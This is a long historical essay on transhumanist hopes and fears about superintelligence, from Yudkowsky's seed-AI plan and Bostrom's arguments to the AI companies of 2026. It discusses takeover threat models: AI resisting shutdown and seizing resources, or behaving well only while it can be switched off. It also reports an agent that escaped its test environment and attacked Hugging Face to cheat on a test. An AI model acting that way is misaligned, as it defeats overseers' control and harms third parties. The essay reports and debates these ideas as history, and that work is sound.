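The plan, which Yudkowsky posted to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. His best existing example was EURISKO, the program whose spaceship fleets had impressed Drexler. He thought a mind was too complex for one small team to write, so volunteers would develop the core of the program in the open, and companies would pay for the rest by using it. AI would first be used commercially as a programmer's assistant, finding bugs and cutting the cost of software, because he thought source code was the material it was naturally suited to. This was a good guess, since writing code did become one of the first large businesses for AI, though a quarter of a century later and with a quite different kind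 of program.

The last step was to run the finished program on rented supercomputers. Under the plan, any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system counts as a failure, and a war with billions of deaths would probably be "at least a partial failure". The plan proposes raising money through a non-profit organisation that would appeal to Silicon Valley millionaires.

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who knew him from the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky was 20. The founders soon dropped the open project and the AI industry in favour of a small private team, because Yudkowsky now thought a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had supposed. When the Institute became a tax-exempt charity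 the next spring, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described its long-term purpose, which was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass human beings. The Institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

Other people were also trying to build general AI, but not all of them had been led to it by their reading, as Yudkowsky clearly had. In 1997 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who also wrote about the Extropians, co-founded a company in New York, later called Webmind, whose founders hoped to grow a thinking machine out of software spread across many computers. Goertzel shared the Institute's aim and became its director of research in 2007. But Webmind, which closed in 2001, was also a business that sold tools for sorting text and predicting markets,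 and there is little evidence that the daily death toll or a race with nanotechnology led him to start it.

The Institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky's 1996 argument had no need for the word "Friendly", because it held that a great enough mind would be good without anyone's help. He wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as he was losing confidence in that argument. In it, he asked whether such a mind would be benevolent, and treated the answer as something its designers would have to decide.

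## 2000 to 2014: why some optimists came to fear AI

While Yudkowsky was planning how to build a superintelligence, Bill Joy, a much better-known engineer, read some of the same authors and decided that nobody should build one. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" came out in *Wired* in March 2000. Markoff (2000), reporting on it for *The New York Times*, noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

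### Joy's essay and the Extropians' reply

Joy took most of his expectations from the optimists. Kurzweil had given him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, and it alarmed him. He accepted Moravec's claim that superintelligent robots might compete with people for resources, and Drexler's that self-copying machines might do enormous damage. He added his own fear that a small group or even one person could use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to kill on a huge scale, because these would require only knowledge, whereas an atomic bomb takes a large plant and rare materials.

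If a million people could make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. Governments can't reliably deter the most hostile of these people in the way they can deter one another.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy hoped scientists would adopt strict codes of ethics, but he told Markoff he doubted anyone could rein in commercial research.

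On the Extropians' mailing list, M. E. Smith noticed that much of Joy's essay resembled Drexler's chapter on dangers, and expected many members to reject it because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Others doubted the forecasts. Brown and Duguid, who studied how people use technology, recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Both groups had assumed the technology would spread as its inventors imagined.

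Max More replied on 7 May in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised health, wealth and military power. A partial ban, he said, would disarm responsible countries and leave the technologies to everyone else. A ban would also be wrong, in his view, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the research might cure. More said he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening "one by one" through ageing.

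More's practical objection is a good one against a ban that only some countries keep, as long as the countries that continue the research can turn their knowledge into a defence, and nobody knew whether they could. His moral objection went further than he needed. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". A person can reasonably make that judgment about their own life, but More was making it about a risk to everyone, including people who had never agreed to take it.

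Max More accepted that a runaway superintelligence was a real danger, and he wanted people to think harder about how to limit it. But he remarked that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward, and he expected people to absorb machine intelligence as it appeared.

The Extropians answered Joy together at Extro 5 in San Jose in June 2001, as part of what Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* calls a "cultural counter-offensive". According to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, Kurzweil described a mock press release in which Sun promised to stop improving its computers because doing so would destroy the human race. He told the audience that people can't keep the good technologies and drop the dangerous ones, because they are the same technologies. He expected defences to keep pace, just as antivirus software had kept computer viruses to a nuisance.

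Kurzweil's comparison with antivirus software is less comforting than he intended. Programmers learn to stop a new computer virus by studying machines it has already infected, and the machines' owners survive the infection. Programmers couldn't learn this way if a defence had to work the first time.

The precautionary principle holds that people should act against a possible harm before science has established its cause, and that whoever wants to introduce a technology should prove it safe. When *Reason*'s reporter asked the 150 or so participants at Extro 5 whether they had heard of it, fewer than ten raised their hands. More made his full case against the principle after an online summit in 2004. *The Proactionary Principle* proposed putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. More argued that people who follow the precautionary principle consider the harm a technology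 might do but ignore the harm of going without it, and that earlier generations who had followed it strictly would have had no X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water.

This is a fair criticism of how people often argue about pesticides or genetically modified crops, but it works less well for superintelligence. Max More wanted people to learn by acting, and to deal with side effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition, but neither is possible after human extinction. His rules also conflict here. One gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, which would make superintelligence a low priority. Another gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and favours the measure with the best expected result, so it might rank superintelligence first.

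### What Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky spoke at Extro 5 on a panel about making superintelligence friendly, and released *Creating Friendly AI* on the conference's opening day. It was originally planned as a small supplement to another paper. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft to a mailing list that April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, it was already twice as long as the rest of that paper.

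By then he classed AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. In one of his examples, an AI asked to solve a famous mathematics problem turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it. He thought people could not control such a machine by force, and wrote that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He believed its designers had to make it want what was good for people.

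Yudkowsky was still confident that this could be done, and soon. He expected the work on Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the AI. As a safeguard, he hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would understand what its programmers had been trying to achieve and do the right thing even if all of them had described it wrongly.

He even had a new argument for hurrying. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, until any good programmer could do it, but they don't make it easier to build a Friendly one, because that takes understanding. So the longer people wait, the more likely it is that someone careless will build an AI first. This argument leaves out what people could learn about Friendliness while they waited.

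The break came late in 2002, by his own later dating, and he explained it in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences, he reconstructed what he had believed in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore that case when they decide what to do.
3. If it has one, people have failed to find it for 2,500 years, and a superintelligence could.

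By this reasoning, people should build a superintelligence, and anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity had to accept either that this would be right or that nothing was right.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had misunderstood the word "should". He had imagined rightness as a force that any mind would feel once it understood what was right. The argument therefore leaves out the case that matters most, in which human lives are worth a great deal and the machine doesn't care about them.

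He also stopped believing that urgency made it reasonable to go ahead on his best guess. He had thought so because many people were dying and nanotechnology seemed to be on the way. In 2008 he wrote that an urgent reason for acting on a vague idea does not make the idea correct. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he admitted that for six years he had avoided changing his plans as his beliefs changed, and that he finally had to say, "I'm not ready."

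| Question | 1996 to 1998 | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a superintelligence be good? | Yes, because it will discover what is right | Yes, if its designers start it off well | Only if its designers know exactly what they are doing |
| What if the designers make a mistake? | It hardly matters | A well-made AI should notice and correct it | It may kill everyone |
| When should people build it? | As soon as possible | Soon after computers are powerful enough | Not until they understand the problem |

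Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, objected in the comments. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete design would miss important things. He argued that a small group that took on the harder task with fewer methods would probably finish second and have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness could not be added to a finished AI, because an AI's goals affect its whole design. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that finishing first was no advantage if the machine killed its builders.

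Nesov was right about that, but Legg had found the weakness in the new position. If careless people are going to build the machine anyway, a careful person who refuses to join them saves nobody unless the builders use her results or someone stops them.

Yudkowsky's record is also a reason to discount his confidence, if not his arguments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* credits him with many of the first arguments about AI risk, but says he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. In 1999, for example, he was confident enough in his forecasts about nanotechnology to base deadlines on them. Someone needed to make the case for fearing AI in a way that didn't depend on trusting him.

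### Bostrom's arithmetic

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did much of that work. He had joined the Extropians online in the 1990s, and in 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. That year he also published a paper arguing that superintelligence would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't have to renounce an earlier plan. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that as early as 2001 he wrote that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might prevent humanity from ever reaching a transhuman future.

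That work became "Existential Risks" (2002), the paper that defined the term. In it, Bostrom drew a good deal on Drexler and ranked eleven ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

The next paper turned the movement's largest hopes into an argument for caution. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts by estimating what humanity loses by not having settled space yet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. With the molecular machines of Drexler's *Nanosystems*, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, a figure for which he cited Kurzweil. The number of minds that could live there at once is

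10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each person lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives a second, though the division gives about 3 × 10²⁸. For readers who don't believe in uploading, he also supposes ten billion ordinary people around each star, in which case more than ten trillion possible lives are still lost every second.

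This looks like the best argument for haste that anyone has ever made. Bostrom then shows that it supports the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the chance of survival is already high, the longest delay worth accepting to make it higher is roughly

reduction in risk × length of the future.

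Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years if the future will last a billion years, but a delay of only a hundred years if it will last ten thousand.

The number of stars doesn't appear in the formula. Twice as many stars would double both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so the case for safety over speed rests on how long the future could last. The number of possible lives matters instead when comparing preventing extinction with other uses of the money, such as treating malaria. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

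The conclusion also depends on an assumption about ethics. Bostrom counts it as a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. Many people think instead that morality concerns only those who are alive or who will exist whatever we do, and Bostrom says this view changes the answer. Someone who holds it wants today's people to live long enough to enjoy the new technology, so she has to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. For her, as for anyone counting daily deaths, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about a year, compared with ten million years if people who might never exist also count.

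More had accused Joy of reasoning like Pascal, who thought that even a small chance of eternal life was worth betting on. Bostrom's argument can become the same kind of bet if the risk is tiny and only the size of the future makes it important. But the people who worried about AI didn't think the risk was tiny. When Bostrom's colleagues surveyed participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in 2008, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, which is high enough to take seriously even without counting future lives.

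In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. At first the Institute worked mainly on the ethics of improving human abilities. Bostrom then began a book about catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller.

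The book's central argument is that a machine could destroy humanity without hating it. Bostrom had earlier imagined a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring more energy and material. Bostrom called these instrumental goals, because they are useful for almost any other goal. They could give a machine reason to harm people, who can switch it off and are made of atoms it could use. Bostrom thought catastrophe was a plausible default outcome if the first superintelligence gained a large enough lead over everyone else and its designers had given it the wrong goal.

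The argument is strongest for a machine that tries to get as much of something as possible. A machine with the goal of making exactly a hundred paperclips has less use for the rest of the solar system, although Bostrom replied that it might still spend endless resources checking that it had counted correctly.

### Where the two sides disagreed

The pessimists had to explain why a more intelligent mind wouldn't also be kinder. Bostrom's answer was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Armstrong defended a narrower form of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He began with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Its method of choosing actions works equally well for any goal. He then argued that machines that could exist in the real world might also have arbitrary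 goals.

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that designers could give a machine most human values and still end up with an almost worthless future if they left out even a small part. He imagined a mind with nearly everything that people care about except a dislike of boredom. It might find one excellent experience and replay it for as long as the stars lasted.

The optimists' best reply is that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and is little guide to which ones engineers will build. Companies have to sell their machines, and people won't buy ones that ignore their wishes. This gives some reason to expect decent behaviour from machines that customers can return. Bostrom answered that a clever machine whose goals differed from what people want would also behave well for as long as they could switch it off, so good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence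 of its goals.

Drexler had suggested that AIs could check one another if some turned out badly. In 2001 Yudkowsky explained why he doubted this. He compared the arrival of new superintelligences to turning over cards. Most may be good, but sooner or later the ace of spades appears, representing an aggressive AI that destroys everyone without a perfect defence. If one AI in 52 is an aggressor, the chance that at least one has appeared reaches about 50% by the thirty-sixth AI. Yudkowsky proposed a single Friendly AI, which he called the Sysop, to watch over the whole solar system. This would remove the danger from rival AIs by making everything depend on one design.

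Yudkowsky's argument assumes that one aggressor can beat the 35 others. That depends on how far ahead the aggressor is, which was the main subject of Hanson and Yudkowsky's online debate in late 2008. Suppose two projects are six months apart. If AIs' abilities double every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and the rival can resist. If they double every week, the leader is 67 million times as capable. Hanson expected slower growth because useful knowledge comes in many small pieces that companies copy and sell to one another, so nobody gets far ahead alone. Yudkowsky expected faster growth because a machine that redesigns itself can improve without waiting for others.

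Economic history supported Hanson's view, but no economy has yet included workers who could rewrite their own brains. A balance of power among AIs would also protect AIs before it protected people. Hanson's best answer was a version of his 1994 argument about uploads, that AIs would be reluctant to rob humans because doing so would weaken the laws that protected AIs too.

Kurzweil and More hoped to avoid a contest with the machines by merging with them. More advised people to follow the business strategy of "embrace and extend", absorbing each advance in computing until there was no "us" and "them". But brain implants take longer to develop than software, because they need surgery and years of trials, while an engineer can test a new program in an afternoon. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a faster connection to a computer would not help much anyway, because the eye already sends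 the brain about ten million bits a second and the slow part is making sense of them.

At Extro 5, Kurzweil predicted that by 2040 the machine part of a person's thinking would so outweigh the biological part that the biological part "won't be very important". The person's conduct would then depend mostly on the machine part's goals, so somebody would still have to get those goals right. The optimists can reply that an enhanced person at least begins with human motives and can review each change before making the next. Yudkowsky recognized this advantage. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least a hundred million dollars a year and that computers would keep improving in the meantime.

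In 2001, Yudkowsky and More both disagreed with Joy about whether anyone could stop AI. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He also thought that fear leads people to choose badly between risks. For example, they may prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger, and otherwise a 90 per cent risk of extinction, to a plan with a 20 per cent risk, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5 per cent.

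In 2002 Bostrom proposed a middle course between stopping technological development and rushing ahead. He called it differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This makes sense even to someone who believes that every possible technology will eventually arrive, because survival may depend on the order in which they arrive.

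The claim that restraint always fails, for which More cited nuclear weapons as proof, was also too strong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, but only nine have them today. The optimists can fairly answer that a uranium plant is easier for inspectors to spot than a computer program, and that computing gets cheaper every year while uranium doesn't get easier to enrich. These differences make a permanent ban on AI hard to imagine, but they don't show that governments couldn't delay it by a few years, which is all that many pessimists wanted at first.

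More's argument that people will die during a delay is the optimists' strongest, and Bostrom's paper doesn't refute it for anyone who cares only about people already alive. A sick woman of seventy might rationally accept a risk that her granddaughter should refuse. But More wrote as if the risk of extinction didn't belong in the calculation. It does even on his own terms, because an AI that caused extinction would also kill the sick people he wanted to save.

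### The prize they still wanted

None of these arguments led the pessimists to reject abundance or long life. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the hoped-for result as "life without bound, without end". Everyone alive could upload themselves and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay on Earth as they were. The same share of the Sun's light alone would have given each person about five thousand times as much power as all of humanity used in 2001. Yudkowsky also answered the worry that uploads would become poor by making too many copies of themselves. Anyone creating a new person would first have to give them enough computing power to live on.

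Bostrom still thought that delays in medicine led to deaths. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon that stands for ageing eats thousands of people every day while wise men explain that this gives life its meaning. The people finally build a missile and kill it, and the king grieves that they didn't start sooner. Bostrom could consistently want to hurry with drugs for ageing and wait with superintelligence, because a failed superintelligence might kill everyone, while a failed drug kills only some of the people who take it.

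The pessimists had come to think people were less likely to reach that future by simply building the most capable machine they could. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought reaching it would take knowledge that nobody had. Hanson was much less worried, but he wanted the same future. Soon after the two debated whether one AI might take over the world, each published an essay urging readers to sign up for cryonics, Hanson's under the title "We Agree: Get Froze".

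## 2010 to 2026: hope and fear inside the AI companies

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated superintelligence in 2008, hardly anyone was spending much money on building it. DeepMind began trying to build it in London in 2010, and one of its early investors was a supporter of the Singularity Institute. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were making promises about disease and abundance similar to those in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. Several of them had also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

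### Readers, investors and founders

Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to TIME, he then made a forecast of human-level AI that he still holds, and he took it seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003. He now sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a machine that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, and he expects one that covers the whole range of human thought three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

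AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a name Legg suggested to Ben Goertzel, for whom he had worked at Webmind. In 2008 the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on superintelligent machines. He was both hopeful and worried about AI. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called it his "number 1 risk for this century".

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had become a neuroscientist. That August Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for it. According to The New Atlantis, he appeared on a panel at the 2009 Summit with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing. Thiel told the audience that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was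 natural to get on board and "save the world".

Hassabis met Thiel around the 2010 conference, and Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them. Hassabis had prepared for a year. In Business Insider's retelling, he went to a party at Thiel's house and explained how good chess players use the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer whom Yudkowsky's writings had persuaded to worry about AI, also invested, but people sometimes exaggerate his part. He explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

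Fear had more to do with the founding of OpenAI. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman praised the same book and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December they founded OpenAI with several others, partly so that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would not be alone in the field.

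In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, that "certainly he got many of us interested in AGI", and that he had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling an opponent who by then wanted the work to stop, so the first claim deserves little weight, but he was in a good position to know what had interested him and his colleagues.

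Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Amodei's hopes for medicine come partly from his father's death from a rare illness in 2006. Within a few years, doctors had a treatment that cured most patients with that illness.

### The Culture

Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all pointed to the Culture, a fictional civilisation created by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, as a picture of a good future. Banks described it in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and later books. The Culture is spread among the stars and has no money or poverty. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. Its people spend their time on games, art, love affairs and travel, and most live for 350 or 400 years, although they could live longer.

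Musk named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in Iain Banks's Culture novels and described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Hassabis read the novels as a young game designer and regards them as the best picture of a good future after AGI. Banks had drafted his first Culture stories in the 1970s, before Drexler or Moravec published their books, so this hope reached the founders independently of those books.

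The Minds make nearly all the important decisions. They are kind to people, and Banks didn't have to explain how anyone had made sure they would be. He knew some readers would object. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks the Culture has surrendered to its machines.

Amodei ends his best-known essay with another of the novels, *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture beats the emperor of a cruel society at the game that society uses to choose its rulers. Amodei uses the story to illustrate a belief that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run. Moravec expected competition to strip minds of everything human, and a novel can't settle the disagreement because Banks chose the outcome.

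### What Amodei and Altman promise

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined what would follow the arrival of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he meant millions of copies of an AI that outdoes Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He predicted that biology and medicine would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools, such as the CRISPR method of editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial mechanism that CRISPR uses, but they took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei infers that biology has been short of insight, and that AI could produce such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that it could produce them a hundred times as fast,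 because cells take time to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Drexler had hoped to fit a million years of research into one. Amodei takes seriously the waits that intelligence can't shorten. Even his tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve, because if the steps of a ten-year project have to follow one another, those waits must total no more than a year. He allows about a year to test a drug that works very well, and expects laboratories to run many projects at once.

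Ageing is the hardest case, since a trial may take decades. *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, in Tom's Guide, quotes Amodei's argument that life expectancy could reach 150. It nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so he argues that doubling it again would be "on trend". But most of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood. An American aged 65 could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, and another century of similar gains would leave life expectancy far below 150. Amodei concedes in his footnotes that slowing ageing differs biologically from curing diseases, and that it may be hard to know within ten years whether lifespans have doubled. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible but probably won't happen in the same decade.

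Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the dangers: AI that turns on people, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, dictators who use it to seize or keep power, job losses, and the side effects of rapid change. He suggests the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would make it 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after a decade. At 20 per cent, average income in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000 a year, would take twenty years to reach the present American level of about $75,000.

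Amodei warns that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He worries that democracy depends on governments needing their people's work, and that it may fail once governments no longer need that work. Drexler warned of the same danger in 1986.

Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The day after it appeared, John Clark (2025, *The Gentle Singularity*) forwarded the opening to a mailing list descended from the Extropians'. Altman expected intelligence and energy to become extremely cheap in the 2030s, and thought AI might soon do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. He also proposed a slower version of Drexler's replicators. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots would run the mines and factories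 that make more. If their number doubled every year, there would be a billion after ten years, whereas Drexler's machines would have doubled ten times in less than three hours.

| | Drexler, 1986 | Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Indefinite, once machines can repair cells | Perhaps 150; today's children may live "as long as they want" | No figure |
| Wealth | Goods for little more than the cost of materials | Growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year | Very cheap intelligence and energy; robots that build robots |
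| Pace | Up to a million years of research in one | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Fast, but gradual enough to feel normal |
| Main fears | Runaway replicators, states that no longer need people, AI that displaces humanity | Hostile AI, terrorism, dictatorship, lost jobs and concentrated wealth | AI with the wrong aims; too few people in control of it |

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that Altman treats AI as all upside. That is slightly unfair, because he did say that people must first solve the alignment problem and then make sure that no one person, company or country controls too much of the result. But he gave these problems very little space for someone who, ten years earlier, had called the same technology probably the greatest threat to humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected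 that Altman was reassuring people about a future that, by default, goes badly.

The word "singularity" has changed meaning. In May 2026 Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thought AGI could arrive within four years. In July Altman went further, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026), and Musk agreed. For Vinge, the Singularity was the point beyond which nobody could forecast anything. Altman and Hassabis use the word for a period of rapid change and confidently forecast its results.

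### Ban it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, which now calls itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think those forecasts leave out the likeliest outcome. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues as follows:

1. Companies don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
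2. An AI trained in this way will end up wanting things that match its makers' wishes only under conditions like those of its training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, and they went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
3. A superintelligence that wanted even slightly different things would have better uses for the world's matter and energy than keeping people alive, and it would win any fight over them.

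The first premise is mostly accurate, though researchers can now interpret small parts of these systems. An incident in July 2026 gives the second premise some support. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst, replied that the agent was only trying to finish a task that people had set it, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. The shutdown is reassuring, but Jackson's first point is less so, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is also only trying to finish a task set by people.

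Amodei disputes that strange behaviour in AI systems leads to certain death, and thinks the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, AI systems pick up a range of humanlike characters from human writing instead of pursuing one narrow goal, and further training selects among those characters. He still calls misalignment a real risk, because one of the characters might be paranoid or violent. His argument is a good reason to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but it is based on the systems of 2026, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble from far more capable ones. Amodei also accuses some pessimists of "doomerism", which he describes as thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls that a slur.

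Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty that would forbid anyone to own more than a handful of the most advanced AI chips without inspection. According to Bostrom, they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Amodei thinks that stopping is "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He wants democracies to refuse to sell them chips, which might delay them by a few years, and to use that time to work more carefully. But if a few countries control the supply of chips tightly enough to delay China, they already have part of what they would need to enforce a treaty, which makes his claim that nobody could make authoritarian countries stop harder to maintain.

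### Speed it up, or hand it over

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a reaction against people who wanted AI to slow down. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders argued that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should go along with this tendency of the universe. They inferred what people ought to want from what tends to happen, but a forest fire is also good at using energy, and that doesn't make it desirable.

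Verdon named his computer-chip company Extropic, but e/acc only partly resembles Extropianism. Max More wanted individual people to live longer and become more capable. The founding text of e/acc says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and contrasts e/acc with transhumanism on this point.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a more conventional form in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He named Kurzweil and Julian Simon among his patron saints and listed the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas he opposed. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had long before made the same argument from the daily death toll, and both versions hold only if going faster doesn't kill more people than it saves. Andreessen had dismissed that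 possibility a few months earlier, arguing that AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. But a program can do great harm without wanting anything, as the one that attacked Hugging Face showed on a small scale.

Similar hopes exist without the hostility. Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of progress, describes a future in which people might cure ageing, place atoms precisely and extract so much from seawater and common clay that "There never need be a shortage of any resource". This vision repeats the old reply to *The Limits to Growth* and adds enough AI chips to draw 12 trillion watts. Roots of Progress also suggests that AI might answer every open question in mathematics, beginning with the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which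 maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Richard Sutton goes much further than Andreessen. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. In 2023 he gave a talk arguing that people should prepare for succession, the replacement of humanity by its machines, and should not fear it. He set out his reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025:

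1. No government or organisation can make all of humanity act together.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

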